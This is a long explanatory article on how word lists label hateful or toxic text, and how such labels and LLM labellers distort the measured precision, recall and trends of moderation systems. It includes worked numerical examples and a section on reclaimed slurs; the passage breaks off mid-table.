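# Word lists as labelling rules for hateful and harmful text, and how they distort the evaluation of moderation systems

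## How a word list turns text into labels

A word list, or lexicon, is a fixed set of terms that people treat as signs of hateful, toxic or otherwise harmful text. Internet companies were filtering with such lists by the mid-1990s. Chat platforms, volunteer moderators and researchers still use them, mostly because a computer can search millions of posts for a few thousand terms without anyone having to read the posts. Word lists are also used to label texts for testing moderation systems, though this use gets less attention. A moderation system is software that decides, or advises on, whether a text breaks a content rule. Testing one requires texts already labelled with the right answers, which researchers call the ground truth. Labelling with a word list is much faster than having people read every text, but it assumes that a text with a listed term is harmful and a text without one is not.

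Whether a word list labels hateful text correctly depends partly on what "hateful" means, and there is no agreed definition. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024), a review of datasets in this field, counts any expression that denigrates people for their real or supposed membership of a social group. "Hate Speech" (Barnes, 2022), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes four possible bases for a definition from the legal scholar Robert Post: the harm that speech causes, the kinds of words it uses, its bearing on dignity, and the ideas it conveys. A word list can check only the words. The entry's examples of speech that a country has punished or tried to punish include "Arabs out of France", which contains no insulting word.

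### The matching rule

For a word list $L$ and a text $x$, the labelling rule is $f_L(x) = 1$ (harmful) if at least one term in $L$ occurs in $x$, and $f_L(x) = 0$ (harmless) otherwise. The label does not depend on how many listed terms the text contains beyond the first, who wrote it, or what the rest of the sentence means.

*Denoising Multi-Source Weak Supervision for Neural Text Classification* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines labelling rules more generally, as mappings from a feature to a class, so every document with the feature gets that class. In this scheme a document that matches no rule stays unlabelled, whereas the word-list rule labels it harmless, which is a large extra assumption. When the paper sorted Yelp reviews into positive and negative, each of eight sources of rules matched between 6.8% and 22.2% of the reviews, and the labels were right 68.3% of the time on average.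 A rule with a default label would also have labelled the other 78% to 93%, based only on the absence of a word.

Deciding whether a listed word "occurs in" a text also involves several choices. Software typically converts the text to lower case, splits it into words at spaces and punctuation marks, and compares each word (or, for a listed phrase, each run of words) with the list. The chat platform Discord lets the people who run a community choose how strict the comparison is. According to Discord's developer page *Auto Moderation*, a plain keyword matches only as a whole word with white space around it, and an asterisk before or after the keyword loosens this rule. In examples from Discord's guide for moderators, the keyword "Test Filter" catches "test filter" but not "testfilter", "cat\*" catches "caterpillar", and "\*cat\*" catches "locate" and "scathing".

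Substring matching, which looks for a listed term anywhere inside a word, causes the best-known failure of word lists, the Scunthorpe problem. In April 1996, internet provider AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the second to fifth letters of the name spell an obscenity. Google's SafeSearch had the same problem in the early 2000s. In 2004, Hotmail refused to let Craig Cockburn register under his own surname and at first advised him to replace the "o" with a zero, a substitution people also use to get real obscenities past filters.

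Whole-word matching prevents most of these accidental matches, as does an allowlist of harmless words for the software to ignore. But with whole-word matching, a list of singular nouns misses every plural unless the software first reduces each word of the text to its dictionary form, and an allowlist covers only the accidents that somebody has already noticed. Whole-word matching also doesn't help when a harmless word is spelled the same as an insult. In January 2021 Facebook apologised for muting and banning users who had mentioned Plymouth Hoe, a landmark in Devon. "Hoe" is also used as an insult to women.

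### Four jobs for one list

A false positive is a harmless text labelled "harmful", and a false negative is a harmful text labelled "harmless". The consequences of these errors depend on which of four purposes the list serves.

When a list *labels* texts, both kinds of error enter the ground truth, and a moderation system that makes the same mistakes as the list is scored as correct on them. When a list *selects* texts, researchers use it to pull posts from a large collection for people to label. The labellers can correct the harmless matches, but nobody reads the posts without a match. When a list *filters* texts, it removes matches from a chat, search suggestions or training data, so the false positives are lost and the false negatives remain. When a list *counts* texts, researchers use the share of posts with a listed term to estimate the amount of hate on a platform. False positives raise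 the estimate and false negatives lower it, and the two may cancel, so the estimate can be right even when many of the individual labels are wrong.

### Who made the lists, and for what

Few of the lists in common use began as labelling rules. Hatebase started in 2013 in partnership with the Sentinel Project, a Canadian non-profit that helps communities under threat of mass atrocities, and its founders saw hate speech as a possible early warning of violence. Its definition applies to individual terms rather than whole texts. Hatebase's *What qualifies as hate speech?* lists four questions for contributors to consider about a candidate word: whether it refers to a specific group, whether anyone could use it with malicious intent, whether independent sources document it, and whether finding it in a random tweet would be "potentially meaningful". A word can meet all four criteria and still be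 used innocently most of the time. Hatebase's team knew this, and described vocabulary as "low-hanging fruit" that they would work on before attempting context. They retired the project in 2022, but its archive can still be browsed.

HurtLex is an academic resource for detecting hate speech. In *Hurtlex*, Bassignana, Basile and Patti expanded an Italian list by the linguist Tullio De Mauro and translated it semi-automatically into more than 50 languages, according to the University of Turin.

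The stock-photo company Shutterstock wrote a profanity list to keep embarrassing words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) gives the criterion as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and describes it as subjective. Shutterstock keeps a page of the list's other known uses, which include a tool that blocks offensive words in polls and another that checks place names on OpenStreetMap. IFTAS, an organisation that supports volunteer moderators, refers its readers to the list but warns them to be cautious about word filters in any language.

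The lists differ a good deal in size and content. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) merged nine of them, ranging from 233 to 8,478 entries. Together the nine have 30,062 entries, which shrink to 21,263 after merging. Well over half of the merged terms therefore appear on only one list, so a text's label can easily depend on which list someone uses.

### How the labels go wrong

The errors that remain after careful matching fall into a handful of types. The examples here are mild and mostly invented.

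| Type | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Second meaning | "Curry" is on the list as an ethnic insult, and a post gives a recipe for one | False positive |
| Quotation and counter-speech | "He called her a tart, and I told him to apologise" | False positive |
| Reclaimed use | A women's rugby team names itself the Wenches | False positive |
| Coded term | Members of a forum agree to write "tourists" for an immigrant group they despise | False negative |
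| Respelling | "5nowflake" or "s.n.o.w.f.l.a.k.e" for "snowflake" | False negative |
| Bad translation | Italian "salame" can mean a clumsy fool, and a literal translation puts "salami" on the English list | False positive |
| Ageing | "Karen" turns into an insult after the list is finished | False negative |

Counter-speech answers or condemns hate, and it often has to repeat the offending word to do so. In reclaimed use, members of the group that a slur targets use it themselves, in solidarity or pride. Adding newer insults to an ageing list can also produce false positives. If the compilers add "Karen", the rule flags every post about a woman of that name.

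Many listed terms have more than one meaning. Franzese and colleagues had 6,696 terms left after removing plurals, very short words and words without a usable entry in Wiktionary, a collaborative online dictionary. At least 2,503 of these, more than a third, have both an offensive sense and a neutral one. This count doesn't measure how often people use each sense, which varies from one community to another, but the matching rule treats every occurrence as the offensive one.

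### Measuring the errors

Suppose people have carefully read 1,000 posts and found 80 harmful, and a word list matches 100 of the posts.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed term present | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| No listed term | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged posts that are truly harmful, here 40/100 = 0.40. *Recall* is the share of harmful posts that the rule flags, 40/80 = 0.50. *Prevalence* is the share of all posts that are harmful, 80/1,000 = 0.08. Estimating prevalence from the number of flagged posts would give 100/1,000, or 10%, which is close to the true 8%. With 40 false positives instead of 60, the estimate would be exactly 8%, even though half of the flagged posts would still be mislabelled.

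Plain accuracy is misleading when harmful posts are rare. The rule labels 90% of the 1,000 posts correctly, but a program that flags nothing gets 92%. Chance-corrected measures of agreement account for this. The usual one for two labellers is Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each labeller flagged posts at random at its own rate. Here $p_o = 0.90$ and $p_e = 0.10 \times 0.08 + 0.90 \times 0.92 = 0.836$, so $\kappa$ is about 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The program that flags nothing scores exactly 0. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of labellers.

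Many moderation systems return a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a post counts as harmful. *Average precision* evaluates these systems without a threshold. It ranks the posts from the highest score to the lowest and takes the mean of the precision at the position of each truly harmful post. If two posts out of five are harmful and they come first and third, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3 and the average precision is 0.83. This is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A system that scores at random gets roughly the prevalence, which is the share of posts that are harmful, so the same figure can be good on one test set and worthless on another. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compares collections in which the prevalence differs widely: 7.6% of comments on news sites are toxic by the crowd's labels, against 43.3% hateful in a set of conversations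 that researchers had retrieved from the social network Gab with hate keywords. An average precision of 0.43 would be respectable on the first and no better than guessing on the second.

None of these figures shows where the errors fall. Yue had the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments. It flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without the word "you" and 51% of the non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so toxicity rises with thread depth by Haiku's labels but falls slightly by the crowd's. Yue also proved that even a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 can get such a trend badly wrong. Similarly, the kappa for the table above would be 0.39 whether the 60 false positives were scattered evenly or all came from one group of users.

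### Reliable but not valid

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The word-list rule is perfectly reliable, because two runs on the same posts, with the same list and matching options, agree with a kappa of 1. But its kappa with the human readers in the example is 0.39, however many times it is run. Hardly anyone uses "hateful" to mean "contains a listed term", the definition that would automatically make the rule valid, and Hatebase's own test is only whether a word could be used maliciously.

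Reliability still matters, as the planned closure of the main alternative to word lists shows. Perspective API, a free service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw, has scored short texts from 0 to 1 for toxicity since 2017. Toxicity here roughly means rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the service as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. Its last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

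Perspective is a trained model, but it makes several of the same errors as a word list. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it marked counter-speech as hateful, over-flagged reclaimed slurs and missed hate that readers need background knowledge to recognise. Its scores have also been less repeatable than a list's, because Jigsaw retrained the model without issuing version numbers. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, around 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, so the number of toxic prompts fell by a net 49%. Nobody will be able to rerun the scores after Perspective shuts down, but Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million snippets of text.

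## Scoring moderation systems against a word list: a worked example

A word list can supply labels for training a moderation system as well as for testing one. Gao, Kuppersmith and Huang (2017), in *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech*, did this with tweets from the weeks around the 2016 US presidential election. They collected slurs from Hatebase and two other collections and kept 20 after removing the dated and ambiguous ones. They labelled any tweet containing one of the 20 as hateful, which gave them 8,866 hateful tweets out of 10 million.

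A program then searched those tweets for further slurs. It gave every word $w$ that occurred in them at least ten times the score

$$s(w) = \frac{\text{frequency of } w \text{ in the tweets labelled hateful}}{\text{frequency of } w \text{ in the unlabelled pool}}$$

and put each word with a score above 100 on the list. Any tweet with a learned term then counted as hateful too, and the search began again on the larger set.

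Any word that appears mostly in tweets already labelled hateful gets a high score, including words that people use when they argue about hate. Of the 306 terms the program learned, 45 were in existing slur databases. The researchers judged 86 of the other 261 to be strong slurs. The remaining 175, including "supremacist" and "Zionism", came from discussions of identity and politics. Under the matching rule, a tweet condemning white supremacists would count as hateful.

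A search for slurs misses hate expressed in ordinary words, so Gao and colleagues also used a neural network. They trained it on the tweets labelled hateful and on ten times as many random tweets, which they treated as harmless. The network labelled a tweet hateful when its confidence was at least 0.9. Over four rounds, both methods added the tweets they labelled hateful to a shared set. Gao and colleagues then ran both methods on 62 million later tweets.

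| Method | Tweets flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slur terms, learned alongside the network | 261,183 | 0.565 | 0.398 |
| Network, trained alongside the term search | 483,298 | 0.419 | 0.546 |
| Either of these two | 509,897 | 0.422 | 0.580 |
| Slur terms, learned without the network | 166,535 | 0.318 | 0.143 |
| Similar network, trained on 16,000 human-labelled tweets | 62,226 | 0.791 | 0.132 |

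People measured each system's precision by reading 1,000 of the tweets it flagged. To calculate recall, the researchers also needed the total number of hateful tweets among the 62 million. They estimated it from a random sample of 5,000 tweets, of which 31, or 0.6%, were hateful. With so few hateful tweets in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 0.9%, so the combined recall of 0.58 could be as low as 0.4 or as high as 0.85. The comparison between systems is more reliable, because a different total would multiply every system's recall by the same factor.

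Even at its best, the term list was wrong about more than four in ten of the tweets it flagged. Some of its terms had harmless second meanings, and some tweets used a slur in its reclaimed sense. The definition of hate behind the human labels somewhat favoured the list, because it included tweets that only discussed or paraphrased hate speech, as long as they passed on a stereotype.

Gao and colleagues used the list to train their network but not to score it. Of the tweets that the network flagged, 311,161 contained a listed term and 172,137 did not. Scoring against the list would therefore have given a precision of 64%, compared with the 42% that human readers found.

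### Other machine-made labels

Training on cheap, error-prone labels like these is known as weak supervision. In *Cheap Learning*, Castro-González, Chung and colleagues (2024) describe a version in which a statistical model weights several labelling rules and combines their votes. The rules can use features other than words. One of theirs labels a Wikipedia comment a personal attack if it is longer than a set limit, because some attackers repeat a phrase until they run out of room. Castro-González and colleagues still consider human-labelled test data essential, and they repeat an old criticism that a keyword dictionary's precision or recall is hard to work out without such data.

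The accuracy of machine-made labels depends heavily on the method. Jin, Wanner and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets*, compared three programs that label posts from little more than the names of the categories. On a collection of sexist and racist tweets, X-Class got 99.1% of the labels right, WeSTClass 77.8% and LOTClass 64.4%. Labelling every tweet sexist would have got 63% right. On posts about six target groups, such as women and Muslims, the figures were 93.0%, 35.4% and 51.8% respectively. The task was easier than moderation because the programs only had to sort posts that people had already judged hateful.

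Most classifiers trained on these labels came within a few points of the labels' own accuracy, so the errors carried over. The programs also needed suitable text to learn from. When X-Class picked keywords for the category "Asian" from tweets in which the word occurred four times, its choices included "intelligent", "attractive" and "ignorant".

Researchers have since turned to large language models for cheap labels. In the tests by Castro-González and colleagues, GPT-4 had to say whether Wikipedia comments contained abuse, with no examples to learn from. It reached a macro F1 of about 0.9 when half of the comments were attacks and about 0.8 when some 12% were. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro F1 averages it over the harmful and harmless classes.)

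Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, used a language model to adapt small classifiers to new collections of posts. A classifier trained on one hate-speech dataset did poorly on another, with an average AUC of 0.672. AUC is the chance that a random hateful post gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. Further training on the classifier's own confident labels lowered the average to 0.647, but training on confident labels from the language model LLaMA-3 raised it to 0.861. With 200 to 800 human labels added, depending on the pair of datasets, the classifier did better than every method that used no human labels.

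Low price is a large part of the appeal of automatic labelling. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to find hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. They paid $316 for 3,800 human labels and $28 for 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 labels gave better results with three of the four small language models they trained.

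Some errors in the new labels resemble those of a word list. When Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 a single question about each comment, it tended to label negative comments hostile whenever they contained a word connected with immigration. Asking two separate questions, whether the comment mentions immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively, removed most of this error. In comments about welfare, the share labelled hostile fell from 62% to 34%, close to the human rate. But every model and prompt still over-flagged comments about border control, by 45 to 63 percentage points. Even with the two questions, crowd workers confirmed only 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 labelled hostile. *xList-Hate* (2026) also reports that language models often disagree markedly with one another about the same post. Hakimi and colleagues therefore kept human labels for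 the test set, and the following example shows how scores can change without them.

### Three systems scored against one list

Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts, 1,000 of them hateful, and a word list matches 2,000 posts.

| | Hateful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Unmatched | 600 | 97,400 | 98,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The list is a poor ground truth even though it labels 97,800 posts correctly, an accuracy of 97.8%. Its precision is only 20% and its recall only 40%.

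We now score three moderation systems, treating the list's labels as the correct answers. System A flags every hateful post and no harmless ones. System B is good but imperfect. It finds 70% of the hateful posts, whether or not they contain a listed term, and wrongly flags 300 harmless posts that contain no listed term. System C has learned to react to listed words, so it flags nearly all the posts that contain one, hateful or not, and almost nothing else.

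| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful matched posts flagged | 400 | 280 | 380 |
| Hateful unmatched posts flagged | 600 | 420 | 20 |
| Harmless matched posts flagged | 0 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Harmless unmatched posts flagged | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| All posts flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| **True precision** | 100% | 70% | 22% |
| **True recall** | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| **Precision against the list** | 40% | 28% | 99% |
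| **Recall against the list** | 20% | 14% | 89% |

Scoring against the word list reverses the ranking. System C is the worst of the three on both measures when scored against the true labels, but by far the best on both when scored against the word list, where the perfect system scores poorly.

Scoring against the list would also mislead development. If C's engineers taught it not to flag the 1,400 harmless posts, its true precision would rise from 22% to 100% with no loss of recall. Measured against the list, however, its precision would fall from 99% to 95% and its recall from 89% to 19%, so a team that trusted those scores would undo the change.

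The list in this example is imprecise, but the reversal doesn't depend on that. A list with the same 40% recall but the precision of Gao and colleagues' terms, 56.5%, would match 708 posts, 308 of them harmless. If C flags the same share of these as before, its true precision is now 60%, still below B's 70%, and its true recall is still 40%. Measured against the list, B gets a precision of 28% and a recall of 40%, while C gets 97% and 92%.

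### Where the measured scores come from

Write $P$ for a system's true precision. Some of its correct flags fall on matched posts, and the list confirms only those. Some of its wrong flags also fall on matched posts, and the list confirms those too. If $a$ is the matched share of the correct flags and $b$ the matched share of the wrong ones, the precision measured against the list is

$$P_L = P\,a + (1 - P)\,b.$$

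For B, $a$ is 280/700 = 0.4 and $b$ is 0, so $P_L = 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.28$. For C, $a$ is 0.95 and $b$ is 1, so $P_L = 0.222 \times 0.95 + 0.778 \times 1 = 0.99$. Most of C's measured precision comes from the second term, which counts mistakes that C shares with the list.

Measured recall is the share of matched posts that the system flags. Let $q$ be the list's own precision, $r$ the share of hateful matched posts that the system flags, and $h$ the share of harmless matched posts that it flags. Then

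$$R_L = q\,r + (1 - q)\,h.$$

With $q = 0.2$, four fifths of the weight falls on $h$, which should be zero. B gets $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.14$ and C gets $0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.875 = 0.89$. A system that never flags a harmless post has $h = 0$ and can't score above $q$, so any system with a measured recall above 20% on this list must have flagged some harmless posts.

The 600 hateful posts that the list misses don't appear in $R_L$, so a system's measured recall is the same whether it finds all of them or none. But each one it finds counts as a mistake and lowers its measured precision.

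### When known error rates can repair a score

Suppose we know the list's error rates: 20% of matched posts are hateful, and so are 0.61% of unmatched posts (600 of 98,000). We can then recover a system's true scores from the list's labels, but only if the system's errors are independent of the list's. This means that the system's chance of flagging a post depends only on whether the post is hateful, and not on whether it contains a listed term.

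Under that condition the system flags the same share $R$ of hateful posts in both groups, and the same share $F$ of harmless posts. With $m = 0.0061$ for the hateful share of unmatched posts and $U$ for the share of unmatched posts that the system flags,

$$R_L = qR + (1-q)F, \qquad U = mR + (1-m)F.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$R - F = \frac{R_L - U}{q - m},$$

and putting this back into either equation gives $R$ and $F$ separately.

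For the perfect system this returns a recall of exactly 100%. B almost meets the condition, but its false positives are all unmatched. It flags 720 of the 98,000 unmatched posts, so $U = 0.0073$ and $R - F = (0.14 - 0.0073)/(0.2 - 0.0061) = 0.684$. The corrected recall and precision are both 68.7%, so this small violation leaves them only 1.3 percentage points below the true value of 70%.

C badly violates the condition, and the same formula gives it an impossible recall of 456%. The error is harder to notice for a system D that flags 100 hateful posts, all matched, along with 80 harmless matched posts and 300 harmless unmatched ones. Its true precision is 21% and its true recall is 10%, but the correction gives plausible values of 93% and 45%.

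Methods that score classifiers without any true labels face the same difficulty. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, estimates the accuracy of several classifiers from their decisions alone, using a formula that is correct if their errors are independent. The paper checks this assumption partly by looking for impossible results, like C's 456%, and rejecting groups of classifiers that produce them. But this method can miss violations, and D shows how the assumption can fail without any sign in the output.

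In practice, the condition will often fail. A system trained on list-made labels learns the list's mistakes, as Gao and colleagues' network did to some extent. A system can also learn the same associations from human-labelled data if the hateful examples contain many slurs.

### Errors that follow a word

Replacing the list with a language model doesn't remove the problem. In Yue's study, all seven language models over-flagged comments that contain "you". For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but labelled the same sentence not toxic when "they" replaced "you".

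Let $t$ be the share of toxic comments that a labeller flags and $f$ the share of non-toxic comments that it flags. For any pattern that is a weighted sum of the labels, such as the slope of toxicity against thread depth, Yue proved that

$$\text{pattern in the machine's labels} = (t - f) \times \text{pattern in the human labels} + S.$$

$S$ measures how much the labeller's correct flags and false positives vary with a comment's place in the conversation. If they don't vary, $S$ is zero on average. The errors then only shrink the pattern, because $t - f$ is less than one, and they can't reverse it as long as $t$ is larger than $f$. Errors can create a pattern that isn't in the human labels, or reverse one that is, only if they vary with a comment's place in the conversation.

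In an invented example from Yue, 10% of a forum's comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6. A labeller flags 80% of the toxic comments. It also flags 5% of the non-toxic comments at the top of a thread, and one percentage point more at each level below. Because 90% of comments are non-toxic, the measured toxicity rate rises by 0.9 percentage points per level, although the true rate is constant. The labeller's kappa is 0.58, higher than the 0.43 that Yue measured for a single human rater on the real comments.

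The textbook correction divides the measured pattern by $t - f$, which researchers can estimate by checking the labeller against a sample of human labels. This exactly undoes the shrinking, but it also enlarges any false pattern, because it divides $S$ by a number below one. In the invented forum, $t - f$ is 0.72, so the correction turns the false rise of 0.9 into 1.25.

On the real comments, the correction increased Haiku's false rise from 0.93 points per level to 2.02, while the crowd's labels showed a fall of 0.12. Across 441 combinations of labeller, collection and pattern, the correction moved the result further from the human result 56% of the time.

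To test whether the pronoun itself was responsible, Yue took a sample of the threads and replaced "you" with third-person words in all 24,116 comments that contained it. This removed two thirds of Haiku's false rise. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made the false rise larger, as did giving it more time to reason.

Even with a kappa of 0.9, a labeller that flags as many comments as the crowd could, at worst, produce a fall of 1.30 points per level or a rise of 1.65. Among the labellers that Yue tested, a higher kappa usually went with less distortion, and none with a kappa of 0.6 or more reversed a pattern. But the language models all had kappas well below 0.6, and when they flagged as many comments as the crowd did, the two that agreed best with the crowd produced the largest false rises.

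Because a word list labels text by the terms it contains, its errors depend on those terms and can distort comparisons between groups that use them differently. A list that contains "curry" could label more posts as hateful on a cooking forum than on a gardening forum, even if neither has any hateful posts, and dividing by $t - f$ would widen the gap.

### Human labels on random samples

A dependable remedy is for people to label random posts from both groups, matched and unmatched, and to weight each group by its size. If $\hat{p}_1$ is the hateful share of the matched sample and $\hat{p}_2$ that of the unmatched sample, the estimated number of hateful posts in the worked example is

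$$\hat{H} = 2{,}000\,\hat{p}_1 + 98{,}000\,\hat{p}_2.$$

This requires no assumption about how the list's errors relate to the systems' errors. The matched group also takes few labels to measure. With 500 labels, the estimate of its 400 hateful posts has a 95% margin of error of about 60.

Labelling enough unmatched posts is the main expense. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about 12 hateful posts, each representing 49 in the full collection, but by chance it could easily contain 6 or 18. The estimate of 600 missed posts is therefore uncertain by about 330 either way, and the list's recall could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. Reducing the uncertainty to 100 posts either way would take roughly 18,000 labels, almost a fifth of the unmatched posts. At the 8.3 cents per comment that Hakimi and colleagues paid, 2,000 labels cost about $170 and 18,000 about $1,500. Hiring several people to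 label each post multiplies these costs.

Several readers may be necessary, because hateful posts are so rare that even a few labelling errors can greatly distort the estimate. If labellers wrongly call just 0.5% of harmless posts hateful, the sample of 2,000 will contain about 10 false finds in addition to the 12 real ones, and the estimate of missed posts will rise from 600 to nearly 1,100. Having a second and third person read only the posts marked hateful would catch most of these errors with little extra work, but it wouldn't recover hateful posts that the first reader wrongly marked harmless.

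Ranking systems by recall takes far fewer labels than measuring their recall. People can label a sample of the posts that each system flagged, as Gao and colleagues did, and multiply the precision by the number of flags to estimate how many hateful posts the system found. The system that found more has the higher recall, since the unknown total of hateful posts is the same for both. With 500 labels for each system, B's and C's precision would be known to within about three percentage points. The estimates would be about 700 hateful posts for B and about 400 for C, a gap far too wide to be chance. So 1,000 labels would put the two in the right order, even if their exact recall stayed uncertain.

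Sampling more heavily where hateful posts are likely also reduces the uncertainty. Suppose people still label 2,000 unmatched posts, but take 500 from the 720 that B flags and 1,500 from the rest. The uncertainty in the number of missed posts falls from about 330 to about 210. B's flags affect only which posts people read, and weighting each group by its size keeps the estimate unbiased however bad B is.

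Yue extended this idea with a method called Threadsafe. It uses a language model's scores to set each comment's chance of going to human raters and to predict the labels of the comments that don't. Each human label then corrects the predictions, weighted by the inverse of the comment's chance of selection, so comments that were less likely to be picked count for more. In simulations on the news comments, 250 human labels were too few to rule out Haiku's false rise, and 1,000 were typically enough. Even 8,000 were too few to distinguish the slight fall in the crowd's labels from no change.

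## Reclaimed slurs: when the listed word is not an insult

Human labels only solve this problem if readers can tell which posts are hateful, and they often can't when a group has reclaimed a slur. A gay man may greet a friend with the same f-slur, or even the same sentence, that a stranger shouted at him the day before. The difference is who is talking to whom, which the text of a post often doesn't show.

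### Pride and insular reclamation

The philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes two ways of reclaiming a slur. In *pride* reclamation, members of a group use the slur to express pride in belonging to the group, and present the word as an acceptable name for it, as with "queer". In *insular* reclamation, members use the slur to express camaraderie among themselves, but still present it as an unacceptable name for the group, as with the n-word.

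If pride reclamation succeeds, most uses of the word become harmless, and compilers can delete it from their word list. Insular reclamation leaves the word as offensive as before when outsiders say it, so the list mislabels some text whether or not it includes the word.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) adopts Jeshion's distinction and reviews several others. Claudia Bianchi separates friendly use, which has no political aim, from deliberate subversion of the slur. Adam Galinsky and co-authors describe three levels: a member applies the word to themselves, the group adopts it as a symbol, and finally outsiders accept the new meaning. Mihaela Popa-Wyatt stresses power and points out that stigma members have turned on themselves can keep a whole group from reclaiming a word. On any of these accounts, a word can be reclaimed for some speakers but not for others.

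### One sentence, two authors

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the speaker in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*. They took tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and picked those that used a slur in an apparently harmless way but that Detoxify, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated as highly toxic. They replaced the slur with a blank to make 109 templates, then filled each blank with eight different slurs in turn. Six transgender and non-binary annotators, two for each text, judged whether the text was harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and whether it was harmful if the author did not.

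When the author belonged to the group the slur targets, 15.5% of the texts were judged harmful, compared with 82.4% when the author did not. The choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in these judgements, yet a word list checks only whether a slur is present.

Part of the gap comes from the definition of harm that the annotators worked with. Nine of its eleven clauses, including the pejorative use of a slur, apply only to out-group authors. But even a smaller gap would be a serious problem for a word list, which flags every one of these texts. If a share $s$ of the authors belong to the targeted group, the list's precision is

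$$0.155\,s + 0.824\,(1 - s),$$

which drops below one half once $s$ passes 48%. The formula assumes that both kinds of author write the same sentences, which is unrealistic. Still, it shows how the same list could be fairly accurate on a general forum and mostly wrong in a community of the people it is meant to protect.

The language models of the time had a similar weakness. When GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral flagged a text without information about its author, they were right at most 24% of the time by the annotators' in-group judgements. Specifying that the author belonged to the group barely helped, with a best F1 of 0.39. Adding worked examples with explanations raised the best F1 to 0.53. The models did worst on texts that made the author's membership obvious, for instance by saying "us" about the group, with a best F1 of 0.24.

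### Do members of a group agree?

Dorn and colleagues' annotators agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.80 for in-group authors and 0.60 for out-group authors. However, the researchers also removed 88 texts that one annotator had called harmful and the other harmless. Chance and colleagues made disagreement of this kind their subject. (The "IYKYK" of their title stands for "if you know, you know".)

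They collected about 12,000 posts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word, added texts from existing hate-speech datasets, and chose 100 texts for each word. Through the networks Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, they recruited 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities. Each person labelled the 100 texts for one word, answering seven questions about each text:

1. If the author is in-group, is the slur reclaimed with pride, reclaimed insularly, or neither?
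2. Without assuming anything about the author, is this a derogatory use?
3. Whom is the slur directed at?
4. What is the main context, such as quotation, sarcasm or counter-speech?
5. Is there a second context? (optional)
6. If the author is in-group, should a moderation model report the text as hate speech?
7. If the author is out-group, should it?

Krippendorff's alpha was low for every question. A common standard for high agreement is 0.80.

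| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of reclamation | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Derogatory | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Target | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Main context | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Second context | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Report, in-group author | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report, out-group author | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Some annotators found it hard to distinguish pride from insular reclamation, but this explains little of the disagreement. When Chance and colleagues merged the two into a single "reclaimed" label, agreement (alpha) was still only 0.10 for the f-word, 0.21 for the b-word and −0.03 for the n-word.

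Missing context explains some of the disagreement between annotators. One tweet said that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé and another as nonsense, so they labelled the context differently. Some texts used a listed word in a sense that isn't an insult. Several texts containing the f-slur were about cigarettes, and at least one containing the b-word was about a dog.

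Personal history also came up repeatedly in interviews with seven of the annotators. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word, which they saw as reclaimed by gay men who aren't trans and therefore as out-group language. Someone else might well count the same person as in-group. For the n-word, one interviewee heard more malice in the form ending in "-er" than in the one ending in "-a", a distinction that a list could make by including only one spelling. Interviewees who discussed the b-word said that older people use it mostly as an insult and younger people more often in a reclaimed way.

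### Perspective's hidden assumption about the author

Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators with Perspective. For each text they took the share of annotators who would report it and subtracted Perspective's score for "identity attack", both on a scale from 0 to 1. The average size of the difference, ignoring its sign, was:

| Assumed author | N-word | F-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
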